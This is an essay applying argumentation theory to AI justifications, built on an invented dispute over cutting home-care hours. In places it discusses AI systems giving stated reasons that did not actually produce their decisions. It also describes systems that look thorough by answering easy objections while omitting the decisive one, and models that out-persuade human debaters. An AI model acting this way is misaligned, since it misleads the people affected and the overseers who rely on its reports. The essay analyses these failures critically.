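# Argumentation Theory as a Standard for AI Justifications in Contested Decisions

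## What it means for an AI's reasons to be adequate

Argumentation theory is the study of how people support, attack and defend claims by giving reasons. Philosophers, lawyers, linguists and computer scientists contribute to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) traces the modern field largely to two books published in 1958. One was Stephen Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument*, which attacked the idea that formal logic can capture every significant argument. The other was a treatise by Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca on how arguments persuade an audience. An argument consists of premises and a conclusion that the premises support. In a mathematical proof, the premises guarantee the conclusion, and adding more premises cannot change that. Arguments about what to do are mostly defeasible, meaning that they support their conclusion unless further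 information defeats them.

AI systems now produce many arguments about contested decisions. Banks and public bodies use software to help decide who gets a loan, a university place or a social benefit, and a language model that recommends an outcome can usually generate reasons for it. Those reasons may be fluent and still leave the person affected unsure whether to accept them. Argumentation theory is a natural place to look for a test, since it mainly studies how to tell good reasons from bad ones when people disagree.

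### A disputed cut in home care

Take an invented case. A woman receives 20 hours of home care a week. An AI system reviews her file and recommends cutting this to 12. Four arguments bear on the recommendation:

- **A.** Her assessment scored her "independent", and the guideline gives people with that score 12 hours. So she should get 12.
- **B.** Her nurse reports that she needs help with every transfer, that is, every move between bed, chair and toilet. So the 20 hours should stay.
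- **C.** The nurse's report predates her recovery from surgery.
- **D.** The assessment was a ten-minute phone call.

A and B each support a number of hours that excludes the other. Argumentation theorists call this rebutting. C and D don't support any number. C is a reason to doubt that the nurse's report still describes the woman, and D is a reason to doubt that the score ever described her. They undercut, which means they attack the link between the reasons and the conclusion. Someone could accept C and still think 20 hours is right on other grounds, or accept D and still think 12 is right. None of the four arguments establishes whether she can get out of a chair unaided today.

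### Stated justifications and causal explanations

An AI system's stated justification consists of the reasons it gives for a decision, whether or not they produced it. In the home-care case, that might be argument A. A causal explanation describes what in the system's computation led to the figure of 12 hours. The two may match. But suppose the system had learned from old files that people in the woman's district usually get 12 hours, had chosen 12 for that reason, and had then produced A because letters about care hours generally cite the guideline. A would then be the stated justification but not part of the causal explanation.

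Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, make a similar distinction using the example of a refused loan. An explanation tells the applicant that their income fell below the level needed to cover the instalments safely. A justification defends that threshold on the grounds that the bank's policy is meant to keep applicants out of debts they cannot afford and is based on statistical models and regulatory guidelines. An applicant who fully understands the explanation can still ask what entitles the bank to set that threshold.

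Legal theorists have long recognized this gap in judges' decisions. They distinguish the discovery of a decision, which involves hunches and tacit expertise, from the justification the judge then writes for the parties and the public. Rotolo and Sartor (2023), in *Argumentation and explanation in the law*, add that discovery and justification influence each other, since a judge who cannot find a convincing justification may change the outcome. They also observe that the type of program matters. A rule-based system can build its justification from the inferences it actually made, but for an opaque machine-learning model, someone has to construct a separate justification that mimics the model. Language models complicate this a little because one network produces both the decision and the reasons, but this does not guarantee that either depends on the other.

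How much the gap matters is disputed. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue that it matters little. They rely on a distinction from moral philosophy between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. Their example is a man who fears he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood because the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result. That motive explains his donation but is a poor normative reason for it, because he could have seen his doctor without putting anyone at risk. They also point out that appeal judges assess the reasons in a trial judge's written opinion and do not ask whether the judge privately favours prosecutors. On this view, a patient placed low in a queue for kidneys needs good moral reasons for the placement, and a reconstruction of the computation would not supply them.

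This is partly right. If A is a good argument for 12 hours, it is good no matter what produced it. But appeal judges have the trial record, and the woman may have only a letter. She has to trust that the nurse's report influenced the decision and that the next review will depend on the same considerations. A stated justification that played no part in the decision gives her no reason to trust either. Babic and colleagues allow, in a footnote, that evidence of a bribe would matter on appeal. Tajouri and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a company automatically rejects job applicants from outside one affluent neighbourhood and says that it wants to support the local economy, which may be cover for keeping out poorer or minority candidates. Supporting the local economy is a respectable reason, but few people would accept it without asking whether it was the company's real one.

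### Facts, rules and values

A decision is contested when the people it concerns dispute its facts, the rule that governs it, or the values involved. These disputes usually occur together, but they differ in whether anyone can check the answer.

Whether the woman can get from her bed to a chair unaided is a question of fact that a nurse could answer by visiting her. The guideline might fix 12 hours for everyone with an "independent" score, or it might only set a starting point from which a care manager may depart. That is a question about the rule, and the wording may settle it, but rules often have more than one defensible reading. Babic and colleagues mention the phrase "navigable waters" in the US Clean Water Act. A judge must decide whether it includes wetlands, and geography, shipping history and the drafters' intentions all bear on the choice. A court can end that kind of dispute by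 ruling on it, but this doesn't necessarily mean there was one right answer to find.

Suppose everyone agrees that she manages alone on most days and falls now and then, and that the guideline permits exceptions. Someone still has to decide how much risk of a fall is tolerable if the eight hours would otherwise go to another client, and a home visit cannot settle that. Babic and colleagues argue more generally that the descriptive facts in a model's training data cannot determine which ethical principle to adopt. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) starts from the same premise, that morally charged decisions in real life have no set of correct answers to check against.

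Even a sound justification is inadequate if it addresses the wrong kind of dispute. Tajouri and colleagues found this with Parcoursup, the French national platform for university admission, which draws around 23,000 appeals a year to regional education authorities. Its designers defend it as compliant with the law. Rejected applicants mostly do not deny that, but they believe that a good student deserves the course of his or her choice, and legal compliance does not address this belief.

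The lack of a known right answer also limits what experiments can show. Debate is an oversight method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers, or one attacks the other's answer, before a human or AI judge. According to Henselmans and colleagues, the evidence that debate helps comes from tasks where researchers already know the right answer, such as reading comprehension, mathematics and coding, whereas disputes over values have no such answer to check against.

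### Five questions about one justification

Someone who calls an AI's reasons "good" may mean any of five things.

| Question | Asked of argument A |
| --- | --- |
| Is the argument cogent? | Are the score and the guideline acceptable and relevant premises, and do they together suffice for 12 hours? |
| Does it survive objections? | Does it still stand after B, C and D? |
| Is it faithful? | Did the score and the guideline actually lead the system to 12? |
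| Is the decision correct? | Is 12 hours what she should get? |
| Does it persuade? | Do the woman, her nurse and the care manager accept it? |

The test of cogency comes from the philosopher Trudy Govier and applies to the argument itself. Prakken (2017), in *Argument*, states the second idea, that an argument warrants its conclusion only if someone can defend it against counterarguments. The two overlap, since D is an objection to A and also a reason to find A's first premise less acceptable. But whether an argument survives depends on which objections people have raised. Until somebody mentions the phone call, A faces only B, and C seems to answer B. Once someone raises D, A looks much weaker, though nothing about the woman has changed.

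Faithfulness is a separate matter. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, a 2026 paper on the reasoning that language models write out before they answer, defines a faithful explanation as one that correctly describes, at some level of abstraction, the computation behind the output. A faithful explanation can still be a terrible argument, because the model may have reasoned badly. If the system reports that it chose 12 because most earlier files ended at 12, and that is what happened, the report is faithful but has nothing to do with her needs. The earlier district example shows the opposite, a cogent argument that is not faithful. Outsiders have trouble telling these cases apart. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and have to use proxies, which rest on different assumptions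 and can lead to different conclusions.

Whether the reasons are adequate doesn't determine whether the decision is correct. If she has fully recovered, 12 hours may be right even though a short phone call was a poor way to find out. A careful assessment could also support a cogent argument for the wrong number of hours, if it took place on an unusually good day for her. Where the dispute is over values, the parties may not even agree on what "correct" would mean, so they have to judge the decision more by the quality of the argument.

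That leaves persuasion, which philosophers have distrusted since Plato accused the Sophists of caring about it more than about truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that whether an argument changes someone's mind depends partly on how entrenched their beliefs are and how trustworthy the speaker seems, neither of which bears on how much care the woman needs. Tajouri and colleagues nevertheless give acceptance a central place. Following Perelman, they hold that a justification succeeds when its recipient finds the decision legitimate, but they also require that the recipient be able to endorse the reasons through reasoned deliberation, even when the outcome goes against them. Without that requirement, a system could pass by writing well, and Henselmans and colleagues cite experiments in which frontier models out-persuaded expert human debaters who had prepared and had an incentive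 to win.

### The case for decisions that people can challenge

Objections test an argument only if someone can raise them. The woman cannot bring up the phone call if nobody tells her that the score decided her hours. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) makes this practical point in its case for contestable AI. The OECD's AI principles already call for information that lets people challenge an outcome that harms them. The paper criticizes most AI systems as static because they deliver an output, perhaps with a one-off explanation, and allow no further exchange.

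They distinguish three things a person might contest: the system's output, how it reached that output, and the whole model. The woman could object to the output, 12 hours, whatever the reasons for it. She doesn't need an explanation to do so, though having one would give her more to say. She could also contest how the system reached that output, for instance the step from a phone score to a fixed number of hours in her case, or the whole model, the practice of tying everyone's hours to that score. For these she needs an explanation, because nobody can challenge a step they cannot see.

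Leofante and colleagues require that the system explain its decisions, that the challenger offer grounds, that the two sides be able to interact, and that the system be able to revise its decision-making when a challenge succeeds. The last requirement, redress, separates their standard from ordinary explainable AI, which can expose a fault without correcting it. They give the example of a model that grants loans only to people in continuous employment and treats anyone with a career break as failing that condition. An applicant who is told only that "career breaks" counted against her has little basis for a challenge. If she can see the rule, she can argue that it penalises parental leave, and the lender can add an exception.

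They also want explanations to be faithful, so that challenges address what actually produced the decision. In the home-care case, if the district pattern produced the figure 12, D may refute A without fixing the problem, and the next review will probably produce 12 again with a different argument.

Muralidharan and Savulescu hold that showing why a decision is correct serves contestability better than exposing the algorithm. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, say that contesting a decision requires transparency about both its rationale and the system. Explaining the rationale seems right for someone disputing a threshold or a policy, but it helps less when the fault lies in how the system works.

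Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, require that the person receive enough information to serve as a basis for demanding that the decision be revoked. They doubt that the standard tool, the counterfactual explanation ("a loan would have been approved if income were $5,000 higher"), meets this requirement when the error is in the data. Suppose the woman learns that a lower independence score would have kept her at 20 hours. She would know how the score affected the decision but nothing about the phone call behind it. Huang and Grote also observe that contestability leaves the person affected to detect the error, which is a lot to ask of someone who may need help with basic daily tasks.

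Leofante and colleagues' proposal is a position paper, and they say that complete contestable systems will take considerable engineering. Two years later, *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) still describes existing argumentation-based approaches as focused on contesting single outputs, and tries to extend them to the whole model.

A right to challenge is of little use without a way to judge the challenge, and argumentation theory offers three standards. An argument meets informal standards if it is cogent and withstands the critical questions that go with its scheme, or common pattern. Formal models treat arguments as points in a graph and attacks as arrows, and compute which arguments can be accepted. Burdens of proof determine who must establish a claim and how strong their case must be. They matter most when evidence is lacking. If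 nobody visits the woman to see whether she can manage a transfer, the burden of proof determines whether she keeps her 20 hours.

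## Informal standards: warrants, cogency and critical questions

An AI system that cites a score and a guideline to justify its 12 hours has given an argument in ordinary language. Informal logic is the branch of argumentation theory that evaluates such arguments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic*, it developed in North America in the 1960s and 1970s, when students wanted courses on current issues and their teachers found formal logic poorly suited to judging newspaper columns and political speeches.

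### Toulmin's six parts

In *The Uses of Argument*, Toulmin thought that dividing arguments into premises and a conclusion, as logicians had done since Aristotle, was too crude. He pointed to the courts, where testimony, the interpretation of a statute and a plea for exemption bear on the verdict in different ways. He developed his own layout by imagining a sceptic challenging the claim that Harry is a British subject. The sceptic asks, "What have you got to go on?", and the speaker replies that Harry was born in Bermuda. The sceptic then asks, "How do you get there?" To answer this, the speaker needs a warrant, which is not another fact about Harry but a general rule that permits the step from birthplace to nationality.

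Verheij (2009), in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, describes the remaining parts. Backing shows why the warrant holds. A qualifier, such as "presumably", indicates how strongly the data support the claim. A rebuttal names circumstances in which the warrant would not apply. (Toulmin's word is a little confusing here, because most of these exceptions undercut the argument and do not support an opposite conclusion.)

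| Part | Harry | Argument A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | Harry is a British subject | She should get 12 hours |
| Data | He was born in Bermuda | Her assessment scored her "independent" |
| Warrant | A man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject | People with that score get 12 hours |
| Backing | The statutes on nationality | Not stated |
| Qualifier | Presumably | Not stated |
| Rebuttal | Unless his parents were aliens, or he has become an American | Not stated |

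Half of the right-hand column is empty, and the missing backing probably matters most. As Verheij explains, Toulmin thought that standards of argument vary by field and that the differences appear in the backing. For example, taxonomy backs the rule that a whale is a mammal, and statistics back the rule that a Saudi Arabian will be a Muslim. The care guideline could rest on a statute, on a study of how people with that score cope, or on a budget, and the woman would need to challenge each differently. She could dispute the reading of the statute, ask whether the study included people like her, or argue about whose needs the budget should put first.

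The layout also has a weakness, which A shows. A contains two steps, one from the score to her being independent and one from her being independent to 12 hours. The first step has its own unstated warrant, roughly that people who score "independent" can be taken to be independent. D, the objection about the ten-minute phone call, attacks this warrant. An analyst who treats A as a single step can fill in all six cells without considering the phone call.

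An argument can have every cell filled in and still be bad. A letter would have every part if it gave her 12 hours because of her star sign, with "presumably" as the qualifier, an astrology manual as backing and an exception for twins as the rebuttal. Software that records these parts has the same limitation. In *TRACE*, Chang and Chang (2026) propose that AI agents write down warrants, rebuttals and missing evidence before they make any lasting change. A reviewer could easily spot a blank field in such a record, but would still have to judge what the agent had written in the others.

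Toulmin accepted that people can assess arguments in a field only if they are prepared to work with warrants of some kind. He observed that someone who rejects every step from past facts to future ones cannot make rational predictions. Disputes over values can stall in a similar way if the woman and the care service share no rule for weighing her risk of a fall against another client's hours. Toulmin's layout would show where they disagree but would not help them settle it.

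### The cogency test

Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair offered a test for arguments in their 1977 textbook *Logical Self-Defence*, and Govier (1997) says in *Arguing Forever?* that her version is based on theirs. An argument is cogent if its premises are acceptable to its audience, relevant to the conclusion, and together sufficient for it. A premise is relevant if it gives the conclusion any support, and the premises are sufficient if they give enough support to warrant accepting it. In *Advances in the Theory of Argumentation Schemes and Critical Questions*, Godden and Walton (2007) say that sufficiency also requires that nobody knows of better reasons for the opposite conclusion.

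"Acceptable" is deliberately weaker than "true". On Govier's definition, which Allen (2013) quotes, it must be reasonable for the person addressed to accept the premise. The philosopher Mark Vorobej goes further and defines cogency itself relative to a person and a context. A may therefore be cogent for a care manager who sees only the form, but not for the woman, who remembers the phone call. Her information should count because the letter is for her, and because a system could otherwise pass the test by addressing its arguments to whoever knows least.

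The test can accommodate the problem with the phone call. If A's first premise means only that the form says "independent", the premise is acceptable, but D shows that it is insufficient. If it means that she is independent, D makes it unacceptable. But someone has to think of the phone call first, and the three criteria are too general to prompt that. They also don't define how much support is enough to take away eight hours of care.

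Even an argument that met all three criteria would not settle the dispute. Govier points out that a cogent argument can have a false conclusion, because acceptable premises may be false and good grounds can fall short of proof. For the same reason, both sides can have cogent arguments. Before anyone mentioned the woman's surgery, the nurse's report gave a respectable argument for 20 hours. In *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today*, Blair looked back on 30 years of criticism and still found a place for the three criteria, though in "much-modified roles".

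### Critical questions for an expert's opinion

Douglas Walton's approach was to collect common patterns of argument and attach questions to each. His 1996 book describes about thirty of these schemes, and his 2008 book with Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno has a longer list. The scheme for expert opinion suits an AI system that relies on an assessment:

- Source E is an expert in a field that contains proposition P.
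- E asserts that P is true.
- So P is true.

Six critical questions go with it. Godden and Walton match each to the part of the cogency test that it applies.

| Critical question | What it tests | In the home-care case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expertise: how credible is E as an expert source? | Sufficiency | How well have this assessor's scores held up with other clients? |
| Field: is E an expert in the field that P is in? | Acceptability, or relevance if the argument leaves the field unstated | Can the assessor judge mobility, or only record answers? |
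| Opinion: what did E assert that implies P? | Acceptability | Did the assessor report that she gets up unaided, or did the form add up answers about cooking and dressing? |
| Trustworthiness: is E personally reliable as a source? | Sufficiency | Does the assessor have a target for reducing hours? |
| Consistency: is P consistent with what other experts assert? | Sufficiency | Why does the nurse disagree? |
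| Backup evidence: is E's assertion based on evidence? | Sufficiency | Did the assessor see her get out of a chair? |

The last question leads directly to D, even if the woman has never mentioned the phone call, and the consistency question leads to the nurse's report. The six questions improve on the general test because someone who knows nothing about home care could ask them all and find the main weakness in A.

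However, the scheme covers only the step from the score to her independence. The step from her independence to 12 hours applies a rule, so it needs a different scheme, with questions about exceptions and competing rules.

The list also lacks a question about whether the information is still current. According to Argument C, the nurse's report predates the woman's recovery from surgery. The nurse may be credible, honest and qualified, may have said exactly what the woman's side claims, may have had every colleague agree at the time, and may have watched each transfer. All six questions then have good answers, even though the report is out of date. A questioner could raise the date under backup evidence, but nothing in the wording suggests doing so. Toulmin had seen the general problem. In an example that Verheij retells, all of Jack's sisters had red hair when someone last looked, so Anne,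 one of them, presumably has red hair, unless she has since dyed it.

### Fallacies and the rules of discussion

Textbooks have long taught people to spot bad arguments from a list of fallacies, such as attacking the person, misrepresenting the opponent (the "straw man") or appealing to pity. These lists never amounted to much of a theory, and Charles Hamblin's *Fallacies* (1970) challenged the assumption that arguments of these types are always bad. An appeal to authority, for example, can be a fallacy, but a care service could not operate without relying on its nurses' expertise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that there is no agreed classification of fallacies. It also quotes David Hitchcock, who compares teaching reasoning through fallacies to teaching tennis by demonstrating the common mistakes.

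Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, at the University of Amsterdam, proposed a more systematic account, which they called pragma-dialectics. They describe an ideal discussion whose purpose is to resolve a difference of opinion reasonably. The parties establish that they disagree, agree on rules and starting points, exchange arguments, and decide who has succeeded. A fallacy is then a move that breaks one of ten rules and so obstructs the resolution. The main requirements are these:

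- Neither party may prevent the other from stating or doubting a standpoint.
- Whoever advances a standpoint must defend it on request, with arguments that relate to it.
- An attack must address the standpoint that the other party actually took.
- Nobody may present a disputed premise as agreed, or disown a premise they left unstated.
- The reasoning must be valid once the unstated premises are added, and any scheme must be appropriate and correctly applied.
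- A party whose defence fails must withdraw the standpoint, and a party who meets a conclusive defence must withdraw the doubt.

The remaining rule requires clear language and careful interpretation of what the other side says.

These rules apply to conduct that the other three tools do not cover. If the care service sends A in a letter and answers no queries, it breaks the duty to defend, however good A may be. If the letter treats the guideline as allowing no exceptions, which is what the woman disputes, it presents a disputed premise as agreed. Software that cannot revise its recommendation cannot withdraw a standpoint that has failed. But the rules offer little help to someone who has only the letter and wants to know whether A is any good. To apply the rule on schemes, that reader still needs something like Walton's questions.

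### When is the list of questions complete?

Blair (1998), in *Walton's Argumentation Schemes For Presumptive Reasoning*, asked how to decide which critical questions are the right ones and when a list is complete. He noted that Walton simply supplies a list for each scheme. Blair suggested that the questions are used to find the conditions that tend to defeat an argument of that type. He argued that if the answers reveal none of these conditions, there is no reason to deny the conclusion. But this holds only if the list covers every such condition, and the nurse's outdated report shows how easily one can be left out.

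Godden and Walton are more cautious, and more convincing. In their account, a question belongs on the list if it tests for a common way in which that type of argument falls short of cogency. An arguer must be able to answer any of the questions if someone asks it, but answering all of them isn't enough, because uncommon failures remain. Defeasible arguments are also always open to new information, so an evaluation can only be complete relative to what the parties know at the time. They don't require anyone to ask every question, either. A critic might reasonably skip the list and give a stronger argument for the other side. (Whether the critic must then produce evidence, or can leave that to the arguer, is a matter of burdens of proof.)

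So nobody can certify that a list of critical questions is complete, and in practice whoever writes the form or the software decides what to include. This is tolerable in a classroom, where a teacher can tell students to think of further questions, but more worrying with AI systems, which researchers have begun to question using the lists attached to argument schemes. A developer who optimizes a system against six known questions should expect good answers to those six, but can't infer much about how it will answer others.

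Robert Pinto raises a deeper objection, that fitting a recognized scheme gives an argument no force, because the argument may still have an unacceptable premise or a bad warrant. Godden and Walton reply that a deductively valid argument can also have false premises, and nobody concludes from this that validity is not a standard. They thus keep schemes as standards but concede Pinto's point about individual arguments, so an AI's letter earns no presumption in its favour merely because it has the form of an appeal to an expert.

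### How many objections must an arguer answer?

Johnson later came to think that premises and a conclusion are only the core of an argument. The aim of arguing is to persuade people rationally, and some of them will disagree, so a complete argument also needs a "dialectical tier" in which the arguer deals with objections and alternative positions.

Govier sympathizes with this and cites research by the psychologist Deanna Kuhn in support. Kuhn interviewed 160 people aged 14 to 70 about the causes of unemployment, failure at school and return to crime. Between 30 and 40 percent could not state a position different from their own, and half could not state an objection to their own view. People who can't state alternatives or objections are unlikely to notice what is wrong with their arguments, which is a good reason to make answering objections an explicit duty.

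But she also lists ten difficulties with Johnson's version. Objections usually come after an argument, so an argument can hardly contain the replies to them. The replies are themselves arguments open to objection, which threatens a regress. If the duty covers every objection, nobody can ever finish. In Govier's example, someone makes a complete case on November 30 and hears a new objection on December 1.

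Govier's solution is to distinguish an Exhaustive Case from a Good Case. Both need a cogent main argument. An Exhaustive Case also answers every objection and alternative raised so far, or amends the position in response. A Good Case has to do this only for the significant ones. An objection is significant if it would seriously damage the position or the argument, or if the audience takes it seriously, even when the arguer thinks it silly. Govier admits that she has not solved the problem of choosing which objections and alternatives to answer.

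The Exhaustive Case is a weaker standard than its name implies because it covers only objections that someone has raised. If the woman doesn't mention the phone call, the care service can meet this part of the standard just by answering B with C. A Good Case also leaves out objections that nobody has raised.

A language model could partly fill this gap by generating objections that the woman has not thought of, and might well produce forty in seconds. The main constraint would then be Govier's worry about human arguers, that no one would have the time or patience to follow replies to everything. Somebody has to select which objections to answer, and one possible basis Govier mentions is how easy they are to answer. A system could therefore look thorough by picking 39 easy objections and leaving out the phone call. The critical questions help because they give an outsider at least some idea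 of what should be on the list.

### Do good arguments lead to true conclusions?

If the care service answers all six questions and every objection anyone raises, Walton claims only that its argument creates a presumption that the conclusion is true. An objector then has to produce something against it. Blair thinks that presumptions can be much stronger than Walton suggests. If a doctor has examined an arthritic knee, knows the field and prescribes ibuprofen in line with standard practice, and if nothing counts against the drug, then anyone who doubts the prescription must believe in some exception for which there is no evidence.

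On the epistemic view, the purpose of an argument is to give its audience knowledge, or at least justified belief. Lumer (2026) presents this view in *The Epistemic/Epistemological Theory of Argument* and counts Alvin Goldman, John Biro and Harvey Siegel among its supporters. Their main criticism of pragma-dialectics is that two people can follow all its rules and still agree on something false. For example, the woman and the care manager might both assume, for no good reason, that discharge from hospital means full recovery. They could take this as an agreed starting point, follow every rule, and settle on 12 hours.

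A pragma-dialectician can reply that no method guarantees truth, and that either party may reopen the discussion when new doubts arise. The theory draws on critical rationalism, the view that people make progress by criticizing claims rather than proving them. The reply is a fair answer to anyone who demands certainty, but it is less persuasive here because neither party has a doubt to raise, and a phone call to the surgeon would have revealed the mistake.

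According to Lumer, a good argument asserts that certain conditions are met which, if they hold, guarantee that the conclusion is true or at least acceptable. The argument is suitable for a particular person only if that person already has good reason to believe the premises and can follow the steps. A fails for the woman because she has no good reason to trust the score. Lumer also notes that all non-deductive arguments depend on a body of information and that, strictly speaking, anyone giving such an argument should specify that information. This requirement is useful for AI justifications. The woman would learn far more from "12 hours, based on the phone assessment of 3 May and the guideline; no home visit on file" than from A.

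In *An epistemological appraisal of Walton's argument schemes* (2022), Lumer calls the schemes neither effective nor truly justified, and in *Walton's Argumentation Schemes* he finds many of them fallacious by epistemic standards. To assess an argument from expert opinion, he would look at how often the expert is wrong. Blair justifies the scheme by arguing that experts have knowledge and that what people know is true, so at least some of what an expert vouches for is true. Blair admits that this is drastically simplified, and it is also compatible with an assessor who is wrong half the time. An error rate is clearly the better guide where one exists, and one could often be obtained for an AI system or a standardized assessment.

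Two psychologists, Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford, developed a Bayesian account of fallacies in 2007 that makes the role of error rates explicit. They measure an argument's strength by how much it should change the probability of its conclusion. For the score, Bayes' rule gives:

*odds after the score = odds before × (chance of that score if she can manage alone ÷ chance of that score if she can't)*

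Suppose, using invented numbers, that before the assessment she is as likely to be able to manage as not. On a home visit, 90 percent of people who can manage score "independent", as do 10 percent of those who can't. The likelihood ratio is 9, so that score raises the probability that she can manage to 90 percent. On a phone call, 90 percent of those who can manage get the same score, but so do 60 percent of those who can't, perhaps because people play down their difficulties. The ratio falls to 1.5 and the probability to 60 percent. D therefore greatly weakens A without being evidence that she needs help.

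The same method explains why one form of argument can be strong in one case and weak in another. Hahn and Oaksford compare "the drug is safe, because tests found no side effects" with "ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't". Both argue from a lack of evidence, but the first is stronger because the tests would probably have revealed any side effects, whereas nobody has a test that would reveal the absence of ghosts. An AI system that writes "the file records no falls" also argues from a lack of evidence. Its argument is strong if a carer logs every fall, but nearly worthless if the woman lives alone.

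The Bayesian account also suggests that surviving critical questions makes a claim more likely if the answers bring in facts that would probably have been different had the claim been false. If someone rings the assessor and learns that there was a home visit after all, the probability of the claim should rise. It should hardly change if the AI system just writes a confident paragraph in reply to each question without consulting anything new.

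An obvious complaint is that people seldom know the numbers. Lumer answers a similar complaint about probabilistic arguments in general by translating phrases such as "very likely" into rough ranges. These ranges are often precise enough to tell a ratio of 9 from one of 1.5. A more serious problem is that anything correlated with the conclusion counts as evidence. If people in the woman's district tend to need less care than average, her address slightly raises the probability that she can manage alone. It may still be an unfair reason for cutting her hours, but Bayes' rule doesn't exclude it. A care service that refuses to answer questions can also satisfy Bayes' rule if its probabilities are right, though it would break the pragma-dialectical rules.

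The epistemic and Bayesian accounts seem stronger on the factual parts of a contested decision. Whether a client can get out of a chair doesn't depend on who won a discussion about it. These accounts have less to offer on values. Lumer's standard for a practical argument is that the action has the highest expected utility of the known alternatives, calculated by multiplying the probability of each consequence by its utility and adding up the results. To apply this standard to dividing eight hours of care between two clients, the parties would first have to agree on how to weigh one client's utility against the other's, which is what they are arguing about. A fair discussion, in which each side has to defend its weighting and answer the other's objections, may be the most that anyone can ask for on that question.

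## Formal models of defeasible argument

Critical questions can reveal the phone call, but somebody still has to work out what follows from it. If D defeats A, it isn't obvious whether B becomes acceptable again, since C still counts against B. Formal models of argument turn this into a calculation. They build on the philosopher John Pollock's distinction between two ways of defeating a reason.

### Pollock's defeaters

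The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* credits Pollock with developing an idea of Roderick Chisholm's into a theory of prima facie, or defeasible, reasons. In *Justification and Defeat*, Pollock divides defeaters into rebutting defeaters, like B's attack on A, and undercutting defeaters, like D's attack.

*Argumentation and Artificial Intelligence* (van Eemeren et al., 2014) retells his standard example of an object that looks red. Its looking red is a prima facie reason to believe it is red. That reason fails if a red light is shining on the object, but the object may still be red, because red things also look red in red light.

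Another of Pollock's examples is closer to the home-care case. In it, people who drive home get there 99 percent of the time, which is a good reason to expect that Jones will. But Jones is too drunk to stand, and drivers in that state get home only half the time. The second figure undercuts the first and leaves no reason to conclude either that Jones will get home or that he won't. D undercuts A in much the same way if scores from short phone calls are much less reliable than scores in general.

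Later writers usually add a third kind of attack, undermining, which denies a premise. The woman would undermine A if she said that a clerk had misread the form and that it didn't score her "independent".

### Dung's argument graphs

Defeaters can themselves be defeated, and Pollock repeatedly revised his account of which arguments survive. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, simplified the problem by ignoring the content of arguments. His framework consists only of a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. In the home-care case, A and B attack each other, C attacks B, and D attacks A.

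His main definitions, slightly reworded, are these:

- A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks a member.
- A set *defends* an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument.
- A set is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains.
- The *grounded extension* is the result of starting with the arguments that nothing attacks, adding whatever these defend, and repeating until nothing changes.

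Nothing attacks C or D, so both go into the grounded extension. The next step is to see which other arguments they defend. C defends A against B by attacking B, but D also attacks A and nothing attacks D, so A stays out. B stays out because C attacks it and nothing attacks C. The procedure therefore stops at {C, D}, which is also the only preferred extension.

So neither the cut to 12 hours nor the existing 20 is justified, and only the two objections stand. This seems right, because the file contains no reliable evidence about what she can do today. The model doesn't determine what the care service should do if nobody gathers that evidence. That depends on the burden of proof.

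The result depends on how far the exchange has gone:

| Arguments raised | Grounded extension | Preferred extensions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | Empty | {A} and {B} |
| A, B and C | {A, C} | {A, C} |
| A, B, C and D | {C, D} | {C, D} |
| A, B, C, D and E, a reply to D | {A, C, E} | {A, C, E} |

E might be that the assessor visited her the next day and confirmed the score. E defeats D, so A is accepted again, although nobody has added a new argument in favor of 12 hours.

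Dung sums up the principle in an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best". His opening example has the same shape as A, B and C. One speaker blames the other's government for blocking negotiations because it doesn't recognize his own. The other replies that the lack of recognition is mutual. The first then says that the other's government is a terrorist government, which excuses his side's refusal, and if the exchange stops there he has won. (One can also run the test as a game, a relative of debate between AI systems. In the version that Modgil, in *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning*, describes, an argument is justified if its proponent can answer every attack the opponent is allowed to make.)

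### When the definitions disagree

Researchers call each way of selecting extensions a "semantics". Grounded and preferred semantics give the same result for the full home-care case, but not for A and B alone. Dung illustrates the same disagreement with Richard Nixon, who was presumably a pacifist because he was a Quaker and presumably not one because he was a Republican. The grounded extension is empty, while there are two preferred extensions, each containing one of the arguments.

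A "credulous" reasoner accepts any argument that belongs to at least one extension, and a "sceptical" reasoner accepts only those that belong to all of them. Before anyone had mentioned the surgery or the phone call, a care service could have truthfully reported that its argument for 12 hours was acceptable under preferred semantics, without adding that the argument for 20 hours was acceptable too. A justification that relies on such a calculation should therefore specify the semantics and whether the reading is credulous or sceptical.

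Even a sceptical reading of preferred semantics can accept arguments that grounded semantics doesn't. Suppose, setting C and D aside, that two carers have visited the woman. One reports that her left leg can't take her weight but her right leg is fine, and the other reports the reverse. The reports attack each other, and each also attacks A. Grounded semantics accepts nothing, because it gives no basis for choosing between the reports. Preferred semantics gives two extensions, one for each carer, and B belongs to both, so the 20 hours are justified.

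It's hard to say which answer is better. Either report would refute A, so it may not matter which is true. But the witnesses contradict each other about which leg is weak, so they may both be wrong. Andrews, San Mauro and Spoerl (2026), in *Tenability and Weak Semantics*, call this pattern of attacks on A "floating assignment" and note that in legal settings the answer may depend on the standard of proof.

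In some cases, the usual definitions seem unfair to the person defending a claim. For example, an objection that nothing in the file is reliable, including the objection itself, attacks both an argument A and itself. No admissible set can contain this objection, but it still keeps A out of every admissible set unless another argument attacks it.

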